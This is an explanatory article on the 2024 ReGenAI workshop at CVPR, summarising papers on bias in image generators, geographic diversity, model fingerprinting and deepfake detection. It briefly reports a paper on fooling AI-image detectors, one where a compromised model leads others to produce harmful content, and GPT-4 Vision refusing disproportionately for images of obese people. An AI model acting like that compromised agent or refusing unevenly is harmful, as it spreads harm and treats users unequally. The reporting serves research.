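# ReGenAI 2024: the first CVPR workshop on responsible generative AI

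## The workshop, its organizers and its speakers

ReGenAI, short for Responsible Generative AI, was a research workshop held in Seattle on the morning of 18 June 2024. Generative AI models produce new images, text or sound, and the workshop covered the harm they can do and ways to measure or prevent it. Much of it focused on image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from written descriptions. Researchers presented papers on stereotypes in generated pictures, tracing a picture to the person who generated it, protecting artists from imitation and blocking unsafe output. A second edition followed in Nashville a year later.

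ReGenAI was held at CVPR, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, one of the two largest conferences on how computers interpret and produce images. CVPR received 11,532 papers that year, 26% more than the year before, and had over 12,000 participants from 76 countries and regions (CVPR, 2024). The main conference accepted 23.6% of the submissions. There were also 123 workshops, smaller meetings on a single theme, each with its own organizers and its own choice of papers. Workshop papers are usually shorter than main-conference papers and often report early results, so they carry less weight.

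With that many workshops, clashes were unavoidable, so the workshop chairs sorted the workshops into thematic tracks and spread each track across the two workshop days (CVPR, 2024). CVPR's workshop list puts ReGenAI in the track on generative models, although a separate track on responsible and explainable AI had six workshops. Three of those six ran all day on 18 June, so anyone who attended ReGenAI that morning missed half of each.

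### How the image generators work

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from a prompt, such as "a nurse in a hospital corridor". A neural network called a text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that the image network can use. The program generates an array of random noise. In Stable Diffusion this array is a latent, a compressed stand-in for the image. The early versions represent a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 numbers) by a latent of 64 by 64 by 4 (16,384 numbers), and working on 48 times fewer numbers lets the method run on an ordinary graphics card. At each step the network uses the encoded prompt to estimate the noise in the latent, and the program removes part of it. After a few dozen steps a clean latent remains, and a decoder turns it into pixels. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture.

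Training runs the other way. Developers take a captioned image, compress it to a latent z₀, and mix in random noise ε to get

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so that later steps are noisier. The network sees z_t, the step number and the encoded caption c, and training adjusts it to make the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² as small as possible, where ε_θ is the network's guess at the noise. Nothing in that formula penalizes a stereotype, a copied style or a violent scene. If most of the nurses in the training images are women, a network that draws mostly women is doing its job well by this measure. Nearly everything that the workshop's papers do to image generators is an attempt to add, from outside, something that the training objective leaves out.

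Three more tools come up often. One is CLIP, an OpenAI model with an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to place an image and its caption close together in a shared space. This closeness gives a score for how well a text matches an image, so researchers use CLIP to label images automatically. For example, they score a picture against "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and keep the label with the higher score. CLIP's own biases pass into any measurement that relies on it.

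A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and outputs text or scores. Unlike CLIP, many VLMs can follow written instructions about an image, such as a request to check it against a list of rules.

The Fréchet distance, usually FID, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A chosen network, traditionally an image classifier called Inception, converts every image into a list of features. The mean μ and covariance Σ of the features then summarize each set, and the distance is

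FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

with r for real and g for generated. Lower is closer. The number describes whole sets, so it gives no verdict on any single picture, and it depends on which features the chosen network happens to pick up.

### Organizers and reviewers

CVPR's *ReGenAI* page names only one person for the 2024 workshop, Adriana Romero-Soriano, and gives a Facebook e-mail address as the contact. Any co-organizers that year are unconfirmed, and they may have differed from the following year's ten-person team. Mila's *Adriana Romero Soriano* profile lists Romero-Soriano as a research scientist in Meta's Fundamental AI Research team, an adjunct professor at McGill University and a core industry member of Mila, the AI institute in Quebec. Romero-Soriano's research combines generative models, computer vision and responsible AI, and has most recently focused on the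 quality, controllability and diversity of generated images.

Of the 21 reviewers on record, 17 gave an affiliation with Mila, Meta or Northeastern University in Boston, including two who belonged to both Mila and Meta. The other four came from Columbia, Princeton, Google and the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. Among the reviewers, David Bau and Chengzhi Mao also sat on the panel, and Mao and Reyhane Askari Hemmat of Meta co-authored works on the programme. Such overlap is common at new workshops, where the organizers have to find reviewers among people they know.

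### The programme and the speakers

The tentative schedule ran from 08:30 to 12:30. It began with ten minutes of opening remarks and two half-hour invited talks, by Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy non-profit in Washington. Ten-minute presentations of two accepted papers followed. GELDA is a method for finding which visual attributes an image generator is biased towards, and Latent Directions is a method for shifting such a bias. The poster session lasted 45 minutes and doubled as the coffee break. Björn Ommer of LMU Munich had the third invited talk, followed by ten minutes on My Art My Choice, a technique for altering an artwork slightly so that a generator fails to imitate it. The panel had 55 minutes.

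The programme does not list titles for the invited talks. The speakers' earlier publications provide background but do not show what they said at the workshop.

Nushi's earlier research fits the workshop closely. In 2023, Ranjita Naik and Nushi published *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, which examined who appeared in the images DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion produced from prompts about occupations, personality traits and everyday situations. For many occupations, neutral prompts produced images that left out whole groups of people. More detailed prompts reduced the problem, but this puts the burden on the user and doesn't change the model. For most everyday situations, such as a wedding or a park, images from prompts that named no place most resembled those for the United States and Germany.

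Bogen leads the Center's AI Governance Lab and came to these questions from policy. A 2024 report by Bogen, *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, deals with a difficulty in fairness testing. A company can hardly check whether its system treats groups differently without some information about who belongs to which group, but privacy and past misuse are good reasons to be wary of collecting it. Auditors of image generators also lack this information, because the people in generated pictures don't exist and can't be asked how they identify. A human or a model such as CLIP has to guess from appearance.

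Ommer wrote *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, which appeared at CVPR in 2022, with first author Robin Rombach and three others. Earlier diffusion models mostly removed noise from the pixels themselves, which took a great deal of computing. The paper's method removed it in a compressed latent space instead, and Stable Diffusion grew out of this work. A good part of the workshop's programme was about fixing problems with the technology that Ommer's group had built.

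The panel brought together people who work on quite different parts of the problem. Again, their earlier work is background:

- Milagros Miceli, of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, studies the workers who label data. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang reported fieldwork at annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria. They found that clients and managers largely imposed the categories, and that the labellers' own judgement counted for less than the usual talk of "annotator bias" assumes.
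- Cristian Canton, of Meta, was a co-author of the dataset for the company's 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge, a collection of more than 100,000 video clips with paid actors.
- David Bau, of Northeastern University, studies how knowledge sits inside neural networks. Bau was a co-author of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), an early method for making an image generator lose a chosen style or object.
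- Alex Beutel, of OpenAI, had worked on fairness in machine learning at Google and was a co-author of a 2024 paper on training language models to put a developer's instructions above conflicting ones from users or web pages.
- Chengzhi Mao, of McGill University and Mila, works on robustness, meaning whether a model still gives the right answer when someone tampers with its input. One of the works on the programme, about fooling detectors of AI-generated images, was partly Mao's.

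The panel included Miceli and panelists from Meta and OpenAI. Both companies build image generators, and Miceli studies the people whom such companies, or their suppliers, pay to label data.

### The papers

The programme lists 23 works in no particular order. They can be grouped by the problem they address into three sets of similar size, with some works left over. The workshop's page in the official proceedings, CVF's *ReGenAI* (2024), has only eight papers, each five to eight pages long.

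| Problem | Works on the programme | Of these, in the proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and measurement | 8 | 3 |
| Origin and ownership of images | 6 | 1 |
| Harmful output | 6 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 7 |

The eighth proceedings paper is not on the programme at all.

The works on bias and measurement include GELDA, Latent Directions and two papers from Michigan State University, one on the trade-off between a model's usefulness and its fairness and the other on removing bias from CLIP's predictions. A group at Meta AI that included Romero-Soriano presented a method for making generated images more geographically varied. Researchers at Intel Labs and the National Research Council Canada tested VLMs for bias with counterfactuals, sets of images that differ in a chosen attribute such as the apparent race of the person shown. The remaining two papers concern measurement more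 than bias. F?D examines how the choice of feature network affects the scoring of generated faces, and a paper from Rice University and Google examines a generative model's internal geometry for signs of the model's weaknesses.

Of the six papers on origin and ownership, only My Art My Choice appeared in the proceedings. WOUAF hides a fingerprint in each user's copy of a model so that its images can be traced to that user. D³ deals with detecting deepfakes in general, and DETER with detecting the edited regions of a picture. Both papers have authors at Wuhan and Princeton. Mao and colleagues attacked such detectors. A paper from Autodesk tries to catch "parroting", where a model's output nearly copies something in its training data.

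The works on harmful output are the most varied. LlavaGuard uses a VLM to judge whether an image breaks a safety policy. Two papers describe ways to edit a trained image generator. One locates where the generator stores a piece of knowledge, and the other erases a concept in a way meant to resist attempts to restore it. *Do Not Think About Pink Elephant!* examines how models respond to prompts to leave something out. An Amazon researcher proposed guardrails against harmful recommendations of medical products, and *The Wolf Within* describes how one compromised model in a group of communicating models can lead the others to produce harmful content.

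Three works fit none of these headings:

- Abhishek Kumar Sinha and colleagues, at Indian space research institutions, worked on the adversarial robustness of zero-shot learning, in which a model has to recognize classes of object for which it had no labelled examples.
- Inês Gomes and colleagues, most of them in Porto, stress-tested classifiers at the decision boundary, the region where a model is close to undecided between two answers, and looked for patterns among the ambiguous cases found there.
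- Muhammad Suhaib Shahid and colleagues in Nottingham took up the ethics of generating synthetic MRI views of a person's vocal tract from the face, which means producing what looks like a medical scan of someone who never went into the scanner.

The paper missing from the programme is by Davis Brown and colleagues. It uses model editing, a targeted change to a trained network, to keep a classifier of uranium oxide microscope images working when the images differ systematically from those in its training set. The paper has little to do with generative AI, and it is unclear why it is in the proceedings but not the programme.

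A paper's absence from the proceedings does not mean it was weak. WOUAF and Michigan State's trade-off paper were both in the main CVPR conference the same week, and D³ appeared at the main conference in 2025. Authors who have published a paper elsewhere, or hope to, have reason to keep it out of a workshop's proceedings. Under the 2025 call for papers, authors could submit shortened versions of existing papers, but only new research could enter the proceedings. If the 2024 rules were similar, the eight papers in that year's proceedings are the newest work from the first edition, but not necessarily the strongest.

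### The second edition and after

The second workshop took place on 12 June 2025 at the Music City Center in Nashville. CVPR listed it under "Responsible & Explainable Methods", whereas the first had been listed among the generative models. The 2025 entry lists ten organizers, including Romero-Soriano.

Six of the ten organizers had papers on the 2024 programme. Romero-Soriano, Askari Hemmat, Melissa Hall and Michal Drozdzal co-wrote the Meta AI paper about geographic variety. Ye Zhu co-wrote both D³ and DETER, and Negar Rostamzadeh co-wrote the paper on the internal geometry of generative models. Rostamzadeh was also the contact for another 2024 CVPR workshop, on the ethics of creative applications of computer vision. The other four organizers were Pinar Yanardag of Virginia Tech, Arantxa Casanova of Meta, Utsav Prabhu, and Agata Lapedriza of Northeastern University and the Universitat Oberta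 de Catalunya.

ReGenAI's 2025 site lists eight further people, evidently the speakers and panellists. Two of them, Olga Russakovsky of Princeton and Manuel Brack, had also been authors in the first year, Russakovsky on DETER and Brack on LlavaGuard. The others were Chloe Bakalar and Ankit Jain of Meta, Tamar Rott of MIT, Trevor Darrell of Berkeley, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon and Aishwarya Agrawal of the University of Montreal, Mila and Google DeepMind.

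Submissions were to be four pages plus references, with double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. They could cover any generative model that handled images, video or other visual material. The call for papers listed a much wider range of topics than the first year's papers had covered. These included bias, privacy, copyright and the detection of fakes, as well as the environmental impact of training, the treatment of culture and religion, the law on training data, and participatory methods, which involve the people a system affects in judging it. Another topic was the tension between banning certain prompts and encouraging variety in what models produce.

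CVF's *ReGenAI* (2025) page lists only three papers from that edition in the proceedings. János Horváth wrote on saving energy in AI training, a subject absent from the 2024 programme. Nahid Alam and colleagues examined toxic content in the image and text data behind LLaVA, an open VLM, and ways to reduce it. Yunzhuo Chen and colleagues proposed dynamic watermarks for images from diffusion models, following work on the origin of images in the workshop's first year.

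There was no third edition at CVPR in 2026. ReGenAI appears in neither CVPR's list of that year's workshops nor the proceedings index, CVF's *CVPR 2026 Workshops* (2026). It may have moved to another conference or paused. CVPR 2026 still covered its subjects in separate workshops on machine unlearning, the provenance of generated media and the security of AI-generated content. Yanardag was the contact for a workshop on personalization in generative AI.

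## Measuring and correcting bias in generated images

Measuring bias in an image generator requires choosing which attributes to count and then labeling many images. Earlier audits mostly counted a few attributes that researchers had picked in advance, such as gender and skin tone. Two of the workshop's three contributed talks were about bias, and both relied on other AI models for part of this work. GELDA uses them to choose the attributes and label the images. Latent Directions, which tries to correct a known bias, uses CLIP to score most of its results.

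### GELDA

Researchers tend to find only the biases they look for. Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan (2024), in *GELDA*, try to get round this by having a language model suggest what to look for. The user types a caption such as "a photo of a living room", and the program puts three questions to GPT-3.5:

1. Which N categories of attribute can visually distinguish images that fit the caption? Furniture and colour scheme are typical answers.
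2. What are M examples of each category? Under furniture these might be sofa, coffee table and bookshelf.
3. Are the examples in this category objects, yes or no, and why?

GPT-3.5's answers vary from run to run, so the program asks several times and keeps the most frequent ones.

If the examples are objects, the OWLv2 detector searches each image for them, and GELDA counts an object as present when its detection score exceeds 0.3. If the examples describe the whole image, as styles do, the BLIP model scores the image against a caption for each example and against the user's plain caption. GELDA assigns the best-scoring example as a label only if it scores higher than the plain caption. An image can therefore get at most one label per category of this kind, so GELDA can't record a room as both neutral and monochromatic, even though many rooms are both.

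Kabra and colleagues used 50 attributes per subject, five in each of 10 categories. They applied these to 1,024 images of living rooms generated by Stable Diffusion XL. Over 90% of the rooms contained items such as a coffee table, a sofa, an area rug or throw pillows, and fewer than 10% had bookshelves, blinds or wall sconces. Most had a neutral colour scheme and a "Bohemian" or "Scandinavian" style. They didn't compare the images with real living rooms, most of which also have sofas, so the result shows that the images resemble one another but not how far they differ from real rooms.

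A second experiment did have a reference. The researchers compared 10,000 faces and 10,000 dogs generated by StyleGAN2, an older kind of generator, with the photographs used to train it. The most common attribute in a category was nearly always even more common in the generated set. Smiling expressions and fair skin, for example, were each more than 10% more frequent among the generated faces. Part of this may come from the researchers' use of "truncation", which pulls StyleGAN2's output towards the average. This makes the images look better but reduces variety, so some loss of minority attributes was to be expected.

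The workshop paper gives no figures for the accuracy of the labels, but a longer preprint by Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan (2023), also called *GELDA*, does. It tested the labelling models on three datasets that people had already annotated, using AUC, the probability that a model scores a random image with an attribute above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. BLIP reached 0.78 on clothing, 0.74 on celebrity faces and 0.70 on birds, and OWLv2 got between 0.65 and 0.71. At 0.70, BLIP ranks three pairs in ten wrongly. Labels of this quality can show that nearly every room has a sofa, but they are a poor basis for claims about small differences.

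In the preprint, 12 human annotators checked the results by labelling 200 to 400 images from each of four datasets. BLIP's labels mostly matched theirs for birds' habitats and where cars stood. They matched less often for clothing styles and the colour schemes of the generated living rooms, and the annotators often disagreed with each other about these too. The "Bohemian" finding is therefore less reliable than the one about coffee tables. GPT-3.5's suggestions could also be poor. For cars, it proposed a category called "features" whose most frequent label, "object detection", applied to 0.0% of the images.

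The preprint is mainly about real datasets, where GELDA recovered the known bias that photographs of waterbirds usually have water in the background. The workshop version drops the real datasets and concentrates on generators. It also has the language model write the captions for the labels, whereas the user previously had to choose a template. The preprint states that GELDA is "not accurate enough to replace human annotators". The workshop paper says more mildly that GELDA is not meant to replace them completely, and recommends that users inspect the labels themselves.

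The workshop paper calls GELDA the first automated framework of its kind. *OpenBias* (2024), which appeared two months before the workshop, similarly uses a language model to propose possible biases from a set of captions. GELDA's preprint is older than *OpenBias*, but it called GELDA only the first "semi-automated" framework. *Classifier-to-Bias* (2025) later applied a similar idea to image classifiers, combining a language model with image retrieval to look for biases without labelled data for the task.

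### Latent Directions

Once a bias is known, the obvious remedy is to change the prompt, for instance by adding "female" to "doctor". López Olmos, Neophytou and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Directions*, leave both the prompt and the model alone and change only the starting noise. The method has four steps:

1. Write a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a man", and a target prompt, such as "a photo of a black man". Generate 50 images from each.
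2. Save the latents during generation and pick one denoising step, say the tenth of 50. This gives 100 partly denoised latents, half from each prompt.
3. Train a linear support vector machine on them. This is a classifier that looks for the flat boundary separating two groups with the widest margin. The direction at right angles to the boundary, d_Z, points from the neutral group towards the target group.
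4. To make a new image from the neutral prompt, draw random noise z_T as usual, replace it with z_T + ω·d_Z, and denoise as normal. The weight ω sets the strength of the push.

A latent contains tens of thousands of numbers, and a boundary can almost always separate only 100 examples in a space that large. Successful separation is therefore weak evidence that the direction has captured anything about skin tone or gender. The direction has to be tested on new images.

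López Olmos and colleagues reported very uneven results. For "a photo of a man", the share of Black men among 100 images rose from 8% to 95%. For "a photo of a woman", the share of Black women rose from 1% to 79%. With a direction learned from "man" and "woman", the share of women among doctors rose from 0% to 52%. But the same approach changed the gender split for firefighters, engineers and librarians by only 8, 3 and 2 percentage points, and with 100 images a change of two or three points could easily be chance. The researchers expect better-tuned directions to give better results, but they did not demonstrate this.

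The paper measures success by statistical parity difference (SPD), here the absolute change in the share of images with the desired attribute. It compares the method with prompt debiasing, an earlier technique that removes biased directions from the encoded prompt:

| Prompt and desired attribute | Latent direction, Stable Diffusion XL | Prompt debiasing, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Both, Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
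|---|---|---|---|
| Man: dark skin | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Woman: dark skin | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Doctor: female | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Firefighter: female | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Cleaner: male | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Wedding: Indian | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Wealthy African man's house: no thatch or mud | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.96 |

Only the last two columns come from the same model, so only those two are directly comparable. Adding a latent direction to prompt debiasing helped in every row except firefighter. The figure for the African man's house is uncertain because it is 38% in the paper's text but 0.28 in its table.

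Directions can also be added together. Applying both the "woman" and "dark skin" directions to "a photo of a doctor" produced dark-skinned female doctors. Too large a weight distorts the picture, and the choice of weight mattered more than the choice of denoising step.

### Choosing the target

An SPD near 1 means that almost every image now has the attribute. A generator that answers "a man" with 95% Black men still has a skewed output, just in the other direction. López Olmos and colleagues say that they were testing the largest possible shift, and that a developer can get a fairer mix by applying the direction to only some of the images. If a share p of the images gets the correction and the rest don't, the expected percentage of Black men is

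8(1 − p) + 95p = 8 + 87p.

If p is the fraction of images corrected, an even split requires 8 + 87p = 50, so p is about 0.48. For doctors, the equation is 52p = 50, so nearly every image needs the correction. For firefighters, the direction is too weak to bring the split close to even.

The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to choose the target of 50. A developer could instead aim for each group's share of a country's population, or of the people who do the job, and these can differ widely. The choice is harder in the wedding example, which replaces Western weddings with Indian ones and leaves out all others. The paper leaves the choice to the user, with "ethical, truthful, and responsible considerations in mind". It also cites the criticism of Google's Gemini in 2024 for historically inaccurate pictures. A target that suits "a doctor" may be wrong for a doctor in a particular place and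 century. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, by the Michigan State group, addresses a related choice by estimating how much accuracy a predictor must lose to satisfy a given definition of fairness.

### Biased judges

Latent Directions uses CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt for Stable Diffusion. CLIP is also one of two tools for choosing the best settings, and it scores most of the final images. Using CLIP both to choose settings and to score the results will tend to make the method look better than it is. The categories are also crude. CLIP could label skin tone only as "black" or "white", so a picture of an Asian man had to be counted as one or the other. The 8% and 95% above are shares on that two-way choice.

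Random labelling errors would have a limited effect. If CLIP mislabelled 10% of each group, a real shift of 50 points would show up as 40. Errors that depend on the scene are worse. If a white coat makes the label "man" more likely, CLIP will count some female doctors as men. López Olmos and colleagues report that the attributes CLIP placed closest to the prompt "A wealthy African man and his house" included "poverty-stricken" and "underprivileged". They scored the wedding and house images with a user study instead of CLIP because the fixed classes did not match what was in the pictures.

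One response is to correct the model used to judge the images. *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) adjusts CLIP's image and text representations together so that its labels depend less on attributes such as gender or on misleading background cues.

Howard, Bhiwandiwalla and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals* that text-generating VLMs have biases too. They used 171,000 synthetic images, grouped into sets in which the person's race, gender or physical appearance changes while the occupation and setting stay nearly the same. Four open models answered six open-ended prompts about every image three times, giving over 12 million responses, and GPT-4 Vision answered a smaller selection. One prompt asked for five keywords describing people like the person shown.

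White men made up 8% of the images but got the most competence-related words in LLaVA-7B's keywords 29% of the time. White male doctors got nearly twice as many of these words as White female doctors, and White male engineers got 2.67 times as many as Black male engineers. GPT-4 Vision had the lowest toxicity scores, partly because it sometimes refused to answer. It refused for 23.4% of images of obese men and 21.1% of images of obese women, compared with 2% or less for old, young or skinny people.

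The design is good because it comes close to changing one thing at a time. However, a generator made the images, and if it altered the clothes or expression along with the race, the comparison no longer isolates race. Another weakness is that the toxicity scores come from Perspective, an automatic classifier, so this study also uses one model to score another's output. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* cited the study two years later, in 2026.

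*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) exposed a more basic problem with using VLMs as labellers. It tested whether VLMs could count the parts of familiar things, such as animals, flags and logos, after they had been altered. Five models scored 100% on the unaltered versions, but on the altered ones they gave the count for the familiar version 75.7% of the time. Such a labeller is least reliable on unusual images, which are the ones an auditor of stereotypes most needs it to get right. The same concern applies to LlavaGuard, a VLM that judges whether images are safe.

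The Fréchet distance also depends on a neural network, which turns images into features. Kabra and Balakrishnan's *F?D* (2023), which became a workshop paper in 2024, compared several feature spaces on generated faces. StyleGAN2 consistently ranked above the other face generators, except when the features came from a face-recognition network. Using artificial pairs of faces that differed in one attribute, the researchers also found that features from networks trained on ordinary objects gave hats more weight than eyes or mouths. Whether a company picks the better of two face generators could therefore depend on the metric it chooses. *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, by Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues, examines the geometry of the generator's own output space for signs of poor or unusual images, instead of relying on an outside evaluator.

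### Geographic variety

Bias can also appear in objects and surroundings. A generator prompted for a car in Africa may keep producing the same dilapidated one. *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that steers the generator away from such repetition as it creates images.

The Vendi score estimates how many truly different images a set contains. A program compares every pair of n images, puts the similarities in a matrix K, and computes

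VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. Ten identical images score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. Every fifth denoising step, the method nudges the unfinished image in the direction that raises the score of the set of images already made. On its own this produced odd shapes and colours, so a second nudge keeps the image close to two real photographs of the object, by lowering the score it gets together with them.

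The main measure is F1, which combines realism with coverage of the variety in real photographs. On GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects sent in by people around the world, F1 for the worst-served region, Africa, rose from 0.322 to 0.444, a gain of 37.9% that the paper's introduction rounds up to 40%. Most of the gain came from the photographs, which raised F1 to 0.427 without the push for variety. The push alone raised it to 0.356. On a second dataset, DollarStreet, the photographs alone gave 0.480 and the full method 0.483.

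The Vendi score, which gave the method its name, helped more by keeping images close to real examples than by increasing their variety. Those examples came from the same collections as the test images, so they gave the method some information about the kind of photograph that would score well. The similarity scores rely on CLIP features, and Askari Hemmat and colleagues acknowledge that only a human evaluation could capture how people see the results.

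### Later work inside the model

The workshop's methods mostly work with the generator's inputs and outputs. Later research has examined the network's internal activity. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the neurons' activity as a much larger set of features with only a few active at a time. They then calculate which features most affect a classifier's prediction of an attribute such as gender, and strengthen or weaken only those.

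Their measure of bias is the distance from an equal split, so 0 is perfect balance and replacing one extreme with the other does not improve the score. This suits the purpose better than SPD. For two groups, a 90–10 split scores 0.57. Averaged over four occupations in Stable Diffusion, the gender score fell from 0.564 to 0.046 and the age score from 0.752 to 0.049. Race improved much less, from 0.558 to 0.401. The method needs more preparation than Latent Directions, including 100,000 generated images to train the autoencoder, and someone still has to choose an equal split as the target. The comparison includes a baseline called "Latent Direction", but this is a different method, by Hang Li and colleagues, so its scores are not evidence about the workshop paper.

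In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) find biases by comparing activity in the network's middle layers. They record this activity for "a doctor", "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", and check which gendered version is closer to the neutral one. In Stable Diffusion XL, the male version was closer for all ten professions tested, most of all for pilots. The method can also group thousands of captions by the activity they cause, without a list of suspected biases. GELDA has the same aim but uses a different method. To confirm their results, though, they used CLIP to count men and women in generated images.

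By that count, 23% of Stable Diffusion XL's doctors were women. López Olmos and colleagues found 0% with the same generator, also using CLIP. The prompts differed, which may explain the gap, but it means that "0% to 52%" describes the results for one wording of one prompt. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (ICML 2026) addresses this weakness by automatically generating prompts to find those that bring out the most bias, because a fixed list can miss prompts that still produce skewed images after a model has been debiased.

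## Tracing, detecting and protecting images

People may want to know who made a picture online, whether it is a real photograph, or whether it imitates an artist without their consent. The workshop's papers on origin and ownership address these questions.

### Tracing an image to a user

Stable Diffusion's open code added a watermark in a separate step after generation, and any user could delete that step. *WOUAF* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2023) builds the mark into the model instead. A company that distributes the model generates a random string of bits, called a fingerprint, for each person who downloads it. The company records the fingerprint and sends that person a slightly altered copy of the model. If a harmful image turns up later, the company reads the fingerprint from the image and looks it up in its database.

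Only the decoder, which turns the finished latent into pixels, differs between copies. A small network converts the fingerprint φ into a list of numbers, and an extra layer for each decoder layer converts this list into scaling factors. The factors multiply the decoder's original weights W:

W^φ_{i,j,k} = u_j · W_{i,j,k},

where i, j and k stand for the input channel, the output channel and the position in the filter, and u_j is the factor for output channel j. Every picture has to pass through these weights, so the user has no separate step to switch off.

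Another network learns to read the bits back from the picture. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, with equal weight on each:

L_φ = −Σᵢ [φᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − φᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

L_quality = ℓ(x, D(φ, z))

In the first, pᵢ is the reading network's estimate of the probability that bit i is 1. A guess made with 99% confidence adds 0.01 to the loss if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. In the second, x is a real image, z is its latent, D(φ, z) is the image the altered decoder makes from z, and ℓ measures how different that image looks from x. The fingerprints change at random throughout training, so the system learns to handle any string. Making a copy for a new user then takes less than a second, while Stable Signature, an earlier method, needs up to a minute of extra training per user.

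With 32-bit fingerprints, the reading network got 99% of the bits right on images generated from captions in the MS-COCO dataset. The Fréchet distance to real images was 24.42, compared with 24.48 for the unmodified model, so the fingerprint did not measurably reduce image quality. Stable Signature also reached 99%, with a distance of 24.55. WOUAF's advantage was greater after ordinary processing such as cropping, blurring or JPEG compression, where Kim and colleagues report an 11% improvement in accuracy. When they scaled the denoising network as well as the decoder, accuracy peaked at 89% and the distance rose to 63.48.

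The 99% accuracy is per bit, and the rate at which the company names the right user can differ. Kim and colleagues' basic test accepts a match if chance would produce at least that many matching bits less than 5% of the time. For 32 bits the threshold is 22, which random bits reach 2.5% of the time. That error rate may be tolerable for checking one suspect, but a search through a million users would return about 25,000 false matches for a single image.

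Kim and colleagues therefore require 30 matching bits for a database of a million. Random strings agree that closely about once in eight million comparisons, so an unmarked image should produce 0.12 false matches on average. They tested several thousand unmarked images, which should have produced hundreds of false matches, and found none. This may be because the reading network outputs nearly the same string for most unmarked images, so the test amounted to far fewer independent trials than there were images.

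The strict threshold also makes the system more fragile. If processing lowers the accuracy to 90% per bit and the errors are independent, only 37% of marked images will still have at least 30 correct bits. With a 64-bit fingerprint, which the network also read at 99% accuracy, the company could require 54 matching bits. It would then get about 0.01 false matches per image and, at the same 90% accuracy, still match 95% of marked images correctly.

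Even a reliable match identifies only a copy of the model, which someone other than the registered user may have used. The method also cannot trace images made with the unmarked copies of Stable Diffusion already in circulation.

Kim and colleagues found that strong compression by neural networks could reduce the accuracy towards 50%, the level of chance, although it also damaged the picture. Later work on other watermarks suggests that durability depends on the design and on how much of the picture changes. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) tested eight watermarks against five AI editing tools. After editing alone, seven were still detectable in at least 98.6% of images, but the eighth, Tree-Ring, was detectable in only 63% to 80%. Further distortion after the edit widened the differences.

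Watermarks are less likely to survive more drastic edits. In *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026), an editing model replaced the main subject, the scene or the action in watermarked pictures. The detector flagged 22% to 23% of them, but it also flagged 17% to 22% of edited pictures that had never carried the mark. The designers had trained this watermark to survive only edits that keep the main content. A picture with a new subject is arguably a new picture, though who made the original may still matter for tracing. These watermarks work differently from WOUAF's, so the results are only indirect evidence about WOUAF.

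### Detecting generated and edited images

A fingerprint helps only if the distributor added one. For all other images, a detector has to look for traces that generators leave by accident. These traces differ between generators, and a detector's performance can depend heavily on its training data. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2024) report in *D³* that one existing detector, UFD, scored 83.2% on unfamiliar generators after training on images from the model ADM, but 58.9% after training on images from Midjourney.

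They therefore trained the detector on images from eight generators at once and tested it on images from twelve others. They also gave it both the original of each image and a copy cut into patches and shuffled. Shuffling destroys the scene but keeps the fine texture, where many of the traces are. A frozen CLIP model converts both versions into features, a small attention layer compares them, and a final layer classifies the image as real or fake.

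| Detector | Accuracy, 8 generators seen in training | Accuracy, 12 unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
| CNNDet | 93.3% | 69.9% |
| Patchfor | 97.9% | 78.9% |
| LNP | 88.1% | 71.9% |
| DIRE | 97.6% | 68.4% |
| UFD | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| D³ | 96.6% | 86.7% |

The method beats UFD, which uses the same CLIP model, by 5.3 percentage points on unseen generators. The gain seems to come from the shuffled copy. In a separate check on validation images, the method scored 82.9% on unseen generators with two identical copies of the original, and 87.4% with the original and a shuffled copy. However, it has to run CLIP twice for every image.

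An accuracy of 86.7% is still too low for screening ordinary photographs. If 10 of 1,000 pictures were fake and the detector were equally accurate on real and fake ones, it would catch about nine of the fakes and wrongly flag about 132 real pictures. All 20 generators also date from 2023 or earlier. "Unseen" means only unfamiliar to the detector, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work on the image generators of 2026.

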